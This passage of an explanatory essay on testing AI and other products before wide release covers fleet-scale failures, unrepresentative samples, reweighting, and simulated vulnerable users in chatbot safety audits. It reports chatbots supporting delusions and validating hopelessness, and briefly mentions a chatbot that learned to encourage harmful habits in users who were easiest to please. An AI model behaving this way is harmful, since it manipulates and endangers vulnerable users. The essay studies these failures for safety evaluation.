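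The Austin result may not last. In Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026 and count only crashes with injuries, its rate there is 84% below the human one. The two results could differ because of the kind of crash counted, the later period or both. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by versions of the car that no longer exist. That makes both past failures and past successes weaker guides to how the cars perform now.

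### When many cars need help at once

Some harms don't occur until many people use a system at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

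According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller power outages. During a larger outage, the cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights in one day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the delays added to the congestion.

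A sensible rule for one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose every car needs help again after five minutes of driving, and 20 remote workers each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute.

| Cars on the road | Requests a minute if nobody has to queue | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 17 | 17 |
| 500 | 83 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 167 | 900 |

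With 100 cars, the workers can just about keep up, and each car stops for roughly a minute at a time. With 500 cars, they can get to each one only once every 25 minutes, so each car drives for five minutes and then blocks the road for 20. Having five times as many cars therefore leaves about 24 times as many standing still at any moment.

On real streets, stopped cars can make this worse by blocking each other. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed in images of the outage that some Waymo cars were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately. Smith also speculated that a poor method of sorting requests could lengthen the delays beyond what a shortage of workers would cause.

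A pilot with ten cars could have gone through the same blackout without trouble. Each car would have stopped briefly at some dark lights, received its answer and driven on, and Waymo could reasonably have recorded a success. Repeating that pilot 100 times on different days would not have shown what happens with 1,000 cars on one day. The calculation for rare harms fails here because it assumes that harm to one person doesn't change the risk to another.

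Comparing a new version with an old one wouldn't solve this either. If a tenth of the cars had a new rule that caused jams, the other cars would get stuck in the same jams. The two groups might look equally slow, and the company could conclude that the new rule had made no difference.

People could foresee the problem without a pilot, though. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency plans that accounted for overwhelmed remote workers and driverless cars blocking the road. A company can rehearse part of such an emergency by sending its support staff as many simulated requests as the whole fleet would produce in a blackout.

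## When results from an unrepresentative group still hold, and how to adjust them

Some of medicine's most useful findings come from studies of people who were unrepresentative of the general population. In the 1950s Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors to see how smoking affected their death rates. Doctors are better educated than most people and have easier access to medical care, but smoking causes lung cancer in other people too. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about when a result like this applies to other groups. When it doesn't, statisticians can sometimes adjust it.

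### The case against representative samples

In *Why representativeness should be avoided* (2013), Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch argue that science aims at general truths about causes, whereas a representative sample leads to "particular statements about the world, not general statements about nature". General truths come from careful comparisons between people exposed to a possible cause and otherwise similar people who aren't. A narrow group can make such a comparison easier.

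Elwood (2013) agreed in *On representativeness*. Doctors choose treatments using trials that others ran years earlier, often in other countries, and they don't need to assume that their own patients resemble the participants. Geneticists apply findings from fruit flies to humans because the biological relationships are similar in both. But Elwood called representativeness critical for studies that measure how often something happens.

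In their rebuttal to critics, Rothman and his co-authors agree that public-health officials may need representative samples to describe the health of a particular population. They also acknowledge that researchers have often left out women, children and minorities, but they think recruiting extra members of those groups is more efficient than matching the population's proportions.

A company running a staged release needs a comparison, to learn whether the new version causes more harm than the old one, and a count of how many people the new version will hurt. Rothman defends using unrepresentative groups only for the comparison.

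### A test on UK Biobank

UK Biobank's organisers defend their 5.5% response rate in a similar way. They accept that their unusually healthy volunteers can't show how common a disease is in Britain. But they argue that a study with enough people, and enough variety in their habits and health, can still show what raises the risk of disease.

Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank against representative, general population*, tested this claim by comparing 499,701 Biobank participants with 89,895 people of the same ages from 18 English and Scottish health surveys with an average response rate of 68%. They used national death records to identify who had died and of what. For each of 23 pairs of a risk factor and a cause of death, they calculated a hazard ratio, which is the death rate of people with the risk factor divided by the rate of people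 without it. They adjusted the ratios for age and sex.

| Risk factor and cause of death | UK Biobank | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Ever smoked, cardiovascular disease | 2.04 | 1.99 |
| Diabetes, cardiovascular disease | 3.73 | 3.43 |
| Obesity, cancers linked to obesity | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| High blood pressure, cardiovascular disease | 1.89 | 2.56 |
| Male sex, cardiovascular disease | 3.78 | 2.22 |
| Existing cardiovascular disease, death from it | 4.92 | 2.61 |
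| Ever smoked, lung cancer | 7.60 | 13.42 |

All 23 associations were in the same direction in both sources, and many were similar in size. Batty and colleagues concluded that Biobank's associations seem to generalise.

That conclusion is stronger for the direction of the associations than for their size. In 10 of the 23 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference between the two sources excludes equality, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Someone relying on Biobank would correctly conclude that smoking causes lung cancer deaths, but would estimate a hazard ratio little more than half that in the surveys.

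The surveys are an imperfect standard because about a third of the people invited didn't take part. They also began earlier than Biobank. When Batty and colleagues matched the dates, the results for cardiovascular disease hardly changed, except the one for obesity. There were too few deaths to repeat this check for lung cancer.

### Relaxing the entry rules of cancer trials

In *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021), Liu, Rizzo and colleagues examined whether strict entry rules change a drug trial's results. They used the health records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer to imitate completed trials, comparing the survival of patients who received different treatments. They then changed the entry rules and repeated the comparison.

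Many common rules, including several based on laboratory tests, had little effect on the hazard ratios. When the researchers broadened the restrictive rules, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio for death fell by an average of 0.05. A lower ratio means the drug looked slightly better, so many of the excluded patients might have benefited from it.

This is good evidence that some exclusions are unnecessary. But doctors chose who received each drug and may have avoided giving it to the frailest patients, who would then be missing from the comparison whatever the entry rules. The main result also concerns survival, whereas the danger after RALES came from a side effect that the trial's entry rules had helped to prevent.

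### How volunteering can distort a comparison

Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013), who edited the journal that published Rothman's paper, worried that its argument would become accepted wisdom. They replied that an unrepresentative group can distort comparisons as well as counts. In a large American Cancer Society study of volunteers, for example, heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, even though alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. Ebrahim and Davey Smith suspected that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are unusually healthy in other ways, while moderate drinkers who volunteer are more typical.

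Suppose heavy drinking raises the risk of a stroke by half, from 2 to 3 in 1,000 among otherwise healthy people and from 10 to 15 in 1,000 among people in poor health. If half of the heavy drinkers and half of everyone else are in poor health, the average risks are 9 and 6 in 1,000, and the comparison correctly shows a 50% increase. Now suppose that 90% of the heavy drinkers who volunteer are otherwise healthy, while the other volunteers are still evenly split. The heavy drinkers' average risk drops to 4.2 in 1,000, so heavy drinking appears to reduce the risk of a stroke by 30%.

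Something similar may explain Biobank's low hazard ratio for smoking and lung cancer. Smokers who volunteer for a health study may have smoked less than other smokers, or given up sooner.

A large sample makes this kind of error more convincing, because it narrows the margin of error without correcting the estimate. Ebrahim and Davey Smith expected open access to Biobank's data to produce many small, precise associations of this kind. They made an exception for genetics, since people's genes mostly don't affect whether they volunteer.

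Random assignment, as in a trial or an A/B test, prevents the error in the drinking example because people don't choose their group. But the result may not hold for people outside the test if the product affects them differently.

Richiardi, Pizzi and Pearce (2013) take a position between the two sides. They think representativeness is usually unnecessary, but that saying researchers should always avoid it is too strong. The argument has continued, partly because people use the word in different ways. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* criticises three competing definitions.

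### Relative and absolute harm

Much of the disagreement concerns two ways of measuring an effect. A relative effect is a ratio, such as a doubling of risk, while an absolute effect is a number of extra cases, such as 5 more per 1,000 people. If a product doubles everyone's risk, it causes more extra cases per 1,000 people in groups whose risk was higher to begin with.

In the Biobank comparison, smoking roughly doubled the rate of cardiovascular death in both Biobank and the surveys. But Batty and colleagues' figures work out at about 0.6 cardiovascular deaths a year per 1,000 Biobank participants, compared with about 1.8 in the surveys. Doubling the survey rate therefore adds roughly three times as many deaths per 1,000 people as doubling the Biobank rate. Part of the gap between the two rates probably reflects the surveys' earlier dates.

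This can reverse a decision about a drug. Suppose a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks but doubles the risk of serious bleeding, and both relative effects are the same for everyone. These invented figures show the number of events per 1,000 people in a year:

| | Trial participants | Ordinary patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks without the drug | 20 | 50 |
| Heart attacks with the drug | 16 | 40 |
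| Heart attacks prevented | 4 | 10 |
| Serious bleeds without the drug | 2 | 15 |
| Serious bleeds with the drug | 4 | 30 |
| Serious bleeds caused | 2 | 15 |

If a heart attack and a serious bleed are equally bad, the drug has a net benefit in the trial but does net harm in ordinary use. The trial measured both relative effects correctly, but to find the net harm, researchers would have to combine those effects with ordinary patients' own rates of heart attack and bleeding.

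That calculation works only if the relative effects are the same in both groups, and often they aren't. If a drug gave an extra 1% of people a side effect whatever their starting risk, it would double a risk of 1% but raise a risk of 10% by only a tenth. In the American vaccine figures, males aged 16 or 17 had about 80 times the expected rate of myocarditis after a second Pfizer dose, while men aged 50 to 64 had no more than expected, so a ratio measured in either group would have been badly wrong for the other.

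Nohr and Olsen (2013) give a general reason for caution. How much a cause matters in a population depends on the other causes present, which vary between places and over time. For example, spironolactone is more dangerous where many patients have failing kidneys.

Elwood's fruit flies are useful because scientists know which parts of their biology humans share. There is less reason to expect an AI system to have the same relative effect on everyone, because it can treat people differently. The chatbot trained on simulated users' approval learned to encourage harmful habits only in the 2% who were easiest to please, so comparing the old and new versions among the other 98% would have shown almost no effect.

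### Reweighting

If a company knows how its early group differs from the target population, it can adjust the results by reweighting. It sorts people into types and gives each participant a weight:

weight = type's share of the target population ÷ type's share of the early group

A weight of 2 means that one participant counts as two people. Participants get weights above 1 if their type is underrepresented in the early group and below 1 if it is overrepresented.

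Suppose a pilot has 1,000 people, of whom 98% are robust and 2% are fragile. The product harms 0.1% of the robust people and 5% of the fragile ones. The target population is 85% robust and 15% fragile.

| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| People in the pilot | 980 | 20 |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Expected cases in the pilot | 0.98 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.85 ÷ 0.98 = 0.87 | 0.15 ÷ 0.02 = 7.5 |

The pilot's unadjusted harm rate is about two cases in 1,000 people, or 0.20%. The reweighted rate is

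(0.85 × 0.1%) + (0.15 × 5%) = 0.84%

If a million people then use the product, the unadjusted figure predicts about 2,000 injuries and the reweighted figure about 8,400.

The second prediction is right on average, but it depends on what happens to 20 people, and the share harmed won't be exactly 5% every time. The next table shows how the results vary by chance, assuming that one robust person is harmed in each case.

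| Fragile people harmed | Chance | Unadjusted rate | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 38% | 0.20% | 0.84% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.30% | 1.59% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.40% or more | 2.34% or more |

In more than a third of such pilots, no fragile person is hurt. Reweighting then makes the product look slightly safer, because it gives less weight to the one non-fragile person who was hurt. In most of the other pilots, one more or one fewer injury changes the prediction for a million users by 7,500 injuries.

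Even the pilot with one injured fragile person leaves the harm rate very uncertain. One injury among 20 fragile people is compatible with a true rate in that group of about 0.1% to 25%, so the rate in the target population could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.8%. In this example, a representative pilot of about 150 people would estimate the overall harm rate as precisely as the reweighted pilot of 1,000.

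Calculating the weights also requires knowing how common each type is in the target population. If 10% of people were fragile instead of 15%, the harm rate would be 0.59%, and if 20% were fragile, it would be 1.08%. For a chatbot, the estimate of this share may be little better than a guess.

### People with no weight

Reweighting can't help if a type of person is absent. If the pilot had no fragile participants, their weight would be 0.15 divided by zero, which is undefined. The company could still reweight the robust participants by age, sex or country, but if robust people all had the same risk, the estimate would stay at 0.1%, an eighth of the true rate.

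Senn (2022) quotes a 1938 paper by Frank Yates and William Cochran about choosing sites for farming experiments. Yates and Cochran accepted that researchers could rarely choose sites entirely at random, and saw value in deliberately including extreme conditions. If researchers did that, the lack of randomness would be harmful only "in so far as it results in the omission of certain types".

A company could try to fill the gap with an assumption, for example by extending a trend from adults aged 30 and 50 to people aged 80. But that would be a prediction about people nobody had tested, and testing more younger adults wouldn't make the assumption more reliable.

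The absence can also be hard to notice. *The ECOUTER methodology for stakeholder engagement in translational research* notes that researchers can estimate how common diabetes is by weighting each subgroup by its share of the population, but that the relevant subgroups are often unobserved. A company that records only age and country could see that its pilot included plenty of 40-year-olds from Brazil without knowing that none of them had an eating disorder.

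### Differences that nobody recorded

Reweighting assumes that the fragile people in the pilot face the same risk as the fragile people outside it. This may be false, because the reason someone joined may also protect them. Suppose the fragile volunteers mostly have relatives who check on them, and the harm rate among fragile people in general is 10% instead of 5%. The true rate in the target population would then be 1.59%, nearly twice the reweighted estimate.

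Adjusting for a few known differences can still leave a group unrepresentative. The trial participants studied by Hanlon and colleagues generally did better than ordinary patients, even after adjustment for age, sex and number of other illnesses. Similarly, reweighting UK Biobank by age alone would change how much its 70-year-olds count in the results, but they would still be healthier than average for their age.

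Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe the same difficulty in hiring. An applicant may closely match past employees in everything an employer records but differ in circumstances it doesn't record. Employers also mostly see how the people they hired perform, so their records don't automatically support conclusions about the kinds of applicant they used to reject.

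People who leave a pilot early cause a related problem. If half of the 20 fragile participants drop out, the analysts can double the weights of the other 10, from 7.5 to 15. This works if the people who left were like the people who stayed. If they left because the product had upset them, doubling the weights replaces their bad experiences with the better experiences of those who stayed.

It therefore makes sense to reweight by traits that affect the harm. Adding other traits can make the estimate noisier without reducing its bias. Heavy-user bias is sometimes easier to correct, because the jackknife can be used without a list of user types.

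### Combining human ratings with AI personas

Reweighting is much harder when the results are people's opinions of an AI system's answers, because the opinions can depend on who the raters are and which answers they see, and no two answers are quite alike. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) developed a method for estimating the average rating that a target population would give. It is meant for cases where the available raters are unrepresentative and some of them skip questions, perhaps because the content is upsetting.

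The method adds ratings from AI personas. Researchers describe a person to a language model, for example by age, sex and education, and ask it to rate an answer as that person would. Persona ratings are cheap but can be systematically wrong, so Guerdan and colleagues use them only as a clue to what people would say.

They first train a statistical model to predict human ratings from the rater's traits, the answer's content and the persona's rating. They use it to predict what the target population would say. Then they check the predictions against the real ratings from the early group and subtract the average error, after weighting those raters to match the target population:

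estimate = average prediction for the target population − weighted average of (prediction − real rating)

Suppose 900 younger people and 100 older people rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 7, but half of the target population is older. The younger raters give an average of 6.0 and the older ones 4.4. The plain average is 5.84, but the average for the target population, with equal weight on each age group, is 5.2. Now suppose a model predicts the ratings. It correctly predicts 6.0 for younger people but 5.0 for older ones, which is 0.6 too high, so its average prediction for the target population is 5.5. Its average error, with the same equal weights, is half of 0.6, or 0.3. Subtracting that from 5.5 gives the correct average of 5.2.

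Statisticians call this kind of method doubly robust, because it can succeed if either the predictions or the weights are good. The second step removes the errors in the predictions if the weights are correct. If the predictions are already correct, there are no errors to remove, so bad weights do no damage. If both are wrong, some error remains. In the example, if the analysts mistakenly gave each older rater a weight of 3 instead of 5, they would subtract only 0.18 and get 5.32.

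Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets for which they knew the right answer. One was entirely artificial. Another used 1,000 real conversations from the PRISM collection, with GPT-5 standing in for the human raters. The third used 300 conversations from the DICES collection, each with 25 ratings of harmfulness from real people. The researchers made the early group and the target population differ in both their raters and their conversations. In DICES, for example, the early conversations each involved one kind of harm and the target conversations involved several.

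They then checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the right answer, which should happen about 95% of the time.

| Method | Artificial data | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Persona ratings alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier combined method | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| New method | 100% | 93% | 86% |

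Reweighting alone did surprisingly badly. On PRISM's 100-point helpfulness scale, its average error was about 25 points, compared with 1.3 for the plain average and 0.5 for the new method. An adjustment can therefore be worse than none, even when its formula is correct. The weights had to account for differences in the text of the conversations as well as in the raters, and estimates become very unstable when a few unusual conversations get very large weights. Reweighting is far easier with only two types of user, as in the pilot example.

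The new method also has limits. On PRISM and DICES, its intervals were reliable when the correlation between persona and human ratings was at least about 0.65 (1 would be perfect agreement), and only if the early group and the target population differed no more than moderately. Most of these tests used artificial persona ratings, made by adding errors to the real ones. When actual language models played the personas on DICES, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. Several models still gave results comparable to those from the artificial ratings, and the new method did much better than RePPI with all of them.

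The method needs the same assumptions as ordinary reweighting. Every type of rater and conversation in the target population must have some chance of appearing in the early group, and people with the same recorded traits must give the same kinds of ratings in both groups. If no older person had rated the chatbot, there would have been no way to tell that the prediction for older people was 0.6 too high. Using a persona can get more information from a few ratings by an under-represented group, but it can't show what a missing group thinks. The method also estimates how people would rate an answer, and people sometimes give high ratings to answers that harm them.

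### Stating who took part

Researchers can adjust results from an unrepresentative group only if they know who was in it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people. Under several of these, researchers should define the target population separately from the people they recruited, explain why they chose it, and report how closely the two match, both overall and in each arm of the trial. They should list the entry rules and report how many people were screened, were enrolled, completed the trial and were included in the analysis. They should also name the people and settings the results should not be applied to.

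The guidelines also cover differences between participants. Researchers should choose the subgroups they will compare before they see any results, and measure people's experience with AI before assigning them to a group. They need about four times as many participants to test whether an effect differs between subgroups as to test the effect itself. They should report harms in every arm, including those that aren't statistically significant, and treat a higher dropout rate in one arm as a possible sign of harm.

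*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a result. The template names the population, the kind of AI access, the effect size, the alternative and the study length, and adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. The main finding about Therabot could be stated this way: among adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, who weren't in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis, eight weeks of access to Therabot with staff monitoring improved symptoms more than a waiting list did. A claim that therapy chatbots are safe and effective would leave out nearly all of these details.

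These guidelines are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. They were also written mainly for studies of how well people perform with AI, so they emphasise participants' expertise and familiarity with AI. A safety pilot would also need to report traits such as age, health and isolation, which participants may be reluctant to disclose.

Publishing the number of people and the number of harms for each type of participant would help most. For the pilot of 1,000, that would mean reporting one injury among 980 robust people and one among 20 fragile people, instead of a single rate of 0.20%. A clinic where 40% of patients are fragile could then calculate its expected rate, about 2.1%, and see that this figure depends almost entirely on the one injury among the fragile people.

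## Bringing people at risk, or stand-ins for them, into early tests

No adjustment can supply results for people who were never in the early group. A company has to recruit them or find stand-ins, and it makes sense to try stand-ins first because that exposes nobody to harm. For a chatbot, the usual stand-in is a second AI model that plays a vulnerable user.

### How a model plays a vulnerable user

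*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six things the person wants. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. The person might want, for example, agreement with a false belief or a chatbot to depend on.

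Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each person in conversations of up to ten turns. It was told to steer the chatbot towards a failure without directly requesting instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as supporting delusions. Each profile was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations in total.

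Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for overall concerning behaviour (1.0), followed by GPT-5 (3.0), and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Simulated users with psychosis or mania got the worst replies, and those with OCD got the least bad. Simulated users with no mental health problem got significantly safer replies to the same six kinds of request, so a pilot of healthy people would have made these chatbots look safer than they were.

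Risk tended to build up during a conversation. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, the chatbot's next five replies were also less concerning, though only by about 0.4 points.

To check the scoring, 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had produced them. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the AI judge's and at 0.41 with one another's. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, but their agreement was too weak to provide a firm standard.

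Claude models played the users and judged the results, and a Claude model was rated safest. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9, still below every other chatbot's original score. That comparison mixes two judges, because the researchers didn't retest the other chatbots with GPT-5. But GPT-5.2 rescored all 810 original conversations and largely agreed with the first judge.

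SIM-VAIL tested the models through a developer interface, which leaves out any safeguards and memory that the consumer apps add. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested the public products with MIRROR-Eval, a test from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI. It has six characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, each at two stages of a crisis: suicidal thoughts without a plan, and explicit planning. A model played each character at each stage ten times with each of eight configurations of six products, for a total of 960 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5.4 flagged harmful behaviour such as validating hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

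| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Even the two safest products had at least one flag in nearly half their conversations. Recognising a crisis didn't guarantee a safe response, since Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations and still did badly. The share of Grok's conversations with five or more flags rose from 65% at the stage of suicidal thoughts to 100% at the planning stage, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23% to 10%. Testing only one stage would therefore have given a misleading picture of both products.

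The validation was weaker than SIM-VAIL's. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but nobody reported checking the judge's flags against human ratings. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the large gap between Claude and Character.AI. But Claude had 12 flagged conversations and GPT-5.5 had 20, out of 120 each, so chance or a few wrong flags could account for that difference. A conversation without flags may still fall short of good crisis support.

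### Tests made deliberately hard

OpenAI has built its own tests from conversations selected as likely to draw a bad response. An easy test soon stops being useful because every new model passes nearly all of it. Each of the three tests below has more than 1,000 conversations. The first two columns show how often GPT-5, before and after an October 2025 update, fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

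| Subject | Failures before | Failures after | Fall on the hard test | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The 9% failure rate for suicide and self-harm comes from a test of hard cases, so ChatGPT's failure rate across all real conversations on the subject could be much lower. Suppose 1% of those conversations are as hard as the test cases and have a 9% failure rate, while the rest have a failure rate of 0.1%. The overall rate would be about 0.19%. To calculate the real figure, OpenAI would need to know how common the hard cases are and how often the model fails on the easy ones.

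A hard test may also mismeasure how much a model has improved. If testers picked conversations that an older model had failed, that model will do worse on them than it usually does, and almost any new version will seem to be a big improvement. In two of the three subjects, the fall on the hard test was larger than the estimated fall in real use.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

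Simulated users can make a chatbot look more helpful than it is. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given a scenario directly. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, but the figure was 60.7% when GPT-4o played the patient.

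These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. The failure of the simulation is more worrying than the scores. In scenarios that simulated patients handled well, real people were no more likely to name a relevant condition and only slightly more likely to choose the right care. In 16 of the 30 real conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the person's first message gave only part of the information the model needed.

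The same problem appears in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 tasks to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were more cooperative and gave their details sooner. The GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. When Zhou and colleagues told one simulator how real customers behave, its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which compares simulated users with 1,000 real chatbot conversations, also warns that simulation can give too favourable a picture.

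Simulated patients are also too much alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a psychiatric questionnaire. The models' answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less. On a common depression questionnaire, models playing patients reported all of the first eight symptoms more than 99% of the time, while only about half of real people with similar scores did. The models hardly ever produced a depressed patient who sleeps well, for example.

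This can make a test useless. Suppose a chatbot that assesses patients marks every patient as having every symptom. Tested on simulated patients given only a severity level, it would have looked as accurate as a chatbot that used the patients' answers. With simulated patients based on real people's symptoms, it would have been right on 81% of symptoms, compared with 96% to 98% for the chatbot that used the answers. Giving the model that simulates the patients a real symptom profile restored half to two-thirds of the missing variation.

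Simulation may work worst for the people a company most needs to learn about. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's success with simulated and real customers. The two success rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points across levels of difficulty for American speakers of Standard American English, and by 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* likewise found simulation most reliable for groups whose members respond alike, where it is least necessary.

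Clinicians can check whether simulated conversations are realistic, and in SIM-VAIL they judged about 80% of the messages at least broadly plausible. But a set of plausible messages can still have far too little variety. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another mental health test, adds that nobody knows what to compare the conversations with, because clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people tend to be more direct with chatbots. In a validation study of the same test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians' ratings of a simulated user's suicide risk matched the intended level 71.6% of the time, and 53 of the 59 mismatched ratings were too low. Evidently, some users who were meant to be in danger didn't seem so to clinicians, and it would be unfair to fail a chatbot for missing the same danger.

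Simulated users are much better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a chatbot supports a simulated person's delusion, the company has a real reply to examine and fix. But 1,000 good replies may not rule out faults, because the simulated patients may all have been cooperative in the same way.

Human actors could fill some of the gap. *The Average Patient* also examines a study in which researchers asked healthy students to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. The students denied having symptoms about as often as injured students with the same total scores, and far more often than any model did. They couldn't show how a bad reply would affect an injured person, but they make more varied patients than the models do.

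### What experts and affected communities add

A simulated test finds only what its designers tell the judge to look for. Many child-safety tests count a refusal to answer as a safe response. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people in vulnerable situations, and showed them chatbots' replies to messages based on documented cases of harm. Several thought a refusal could do harm, because a child who finally asks for help and gets none may not ask again.

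The practitioners also objected to replies that looked helpful. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested gifts without mentioning the age difference. In another, a chatbot told a hungry child to talk to a parent, who might be spending the food money on drugs. One practitioner worried that telling children that school staff must report abuse, though accurate, would frighten them into silence. Practitioners liked replies that asked questions before giving advice and directed the child to a trusted adult. These context-aware ratings, from people who have met such children, could help a company write better instructions for an AI judge.

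The practitioners sometimes disagreed, for example about how specific advice should be. They also saw only one message and reply at a time. Cha and colleagues treat the practitioners' judgment as one source of evidence among several.

People from an affected group can suggest harms that developers and clinicians have missed. For *Queering the Audits*, Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026) ran a workshop in which 16 queer people examined four kinds of AI system: therapy chatbots for queer youth, ad-funded chatbots, content moderation, and the labelling of hateful posts to train moderation systems. Participants pointed out that a chatbot trained on therapy transcripts could absorb old ideas of queerness as an illness, and that an advertiser could exploit what someone tells a chatbot about coming out. They also saw a reason not to restrict therapy chatbots too tightly, since a young person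 in a hostile home may have no safe alternative.

The groups had only 30 minutes for their analysis, and they discussed types of system instead of testing actual products. All 16 participants were attending an AI conference, so they weren't typical of queer people. Pranav and colleagues didn't compare the workshop with an ordinary technical audit, so they couldn't show that it found anything such an audit would have missed. Its findings are best treated as ideas to test. For instance, SIM-VAIL's profiles weren't designed to show differences by sex or gender, so a company could add one of a queer teenager who can't safely confide in a parent.

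### Recruiting enough people at risk

At some point the company needs to test with real people. If one user in 200 has a history of psychosis, a random pilot would need about 60,000 people to include 300 of them. The company can instead oversample, which means recruiting more people from a group than its share of the target population would supply, for example by finding those 300 through clinics. Analysts then reweight the results so that the 300 don't count for too much in the overall harm rate.

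Oversampling can give a better estimate than a perfectly representative group of the same size. In the earlier invented example, the product harmed 5% of fragile people and 0.1% of robust ones, or 0.84% of a target population that was 15% fragile. The table compares three pilots of 1,000 people, all reweighted to match that population.

| Fragile people in the pilot | Expected injuries | Typical error in the estimated harm rate |
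|---|---|---|
| 20 (too few) | 2 | 0.74 points |
| 150 (representative) | 8 | 0.28 points |
| 500 (oversampled) | 26 | 0.19 points |

A pilot that oversamples fragile people gives the best information but also injures the most people. A company can reduce the injuries by recruiting fragile participants in small groups, watching them closely and stopping early if something goes wrong.

An early test also has to report each group's results separately. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and dialect or country. The agent's success rate with American participants was 45.2% overall. Among those aged 55 or over, it was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of AAVE. The last figure is uncertain because that group had only 22 members, but the overall rate would not have shown the gap.

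Requiring a minimum number of people from each group prevents a company from expanding a release because of good results from the people who were easiest to recruit. The company can set the minimum with the rule of three. To rule out a harm rate above 1% among people with a history of psychosis, for example, it needs to see no cases of harm in about 300 of them, however many other users have done well.

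### A plan for one chatbot

Suppose a company wants to replace its chatbot with a new version and is worried about users with a history of psychosis. It could proceed in the following stages, which are invented for illustration, and set the rules for stopping before it sees any results.

| Stage | Who takes part | What halts it |
|---|---|---|
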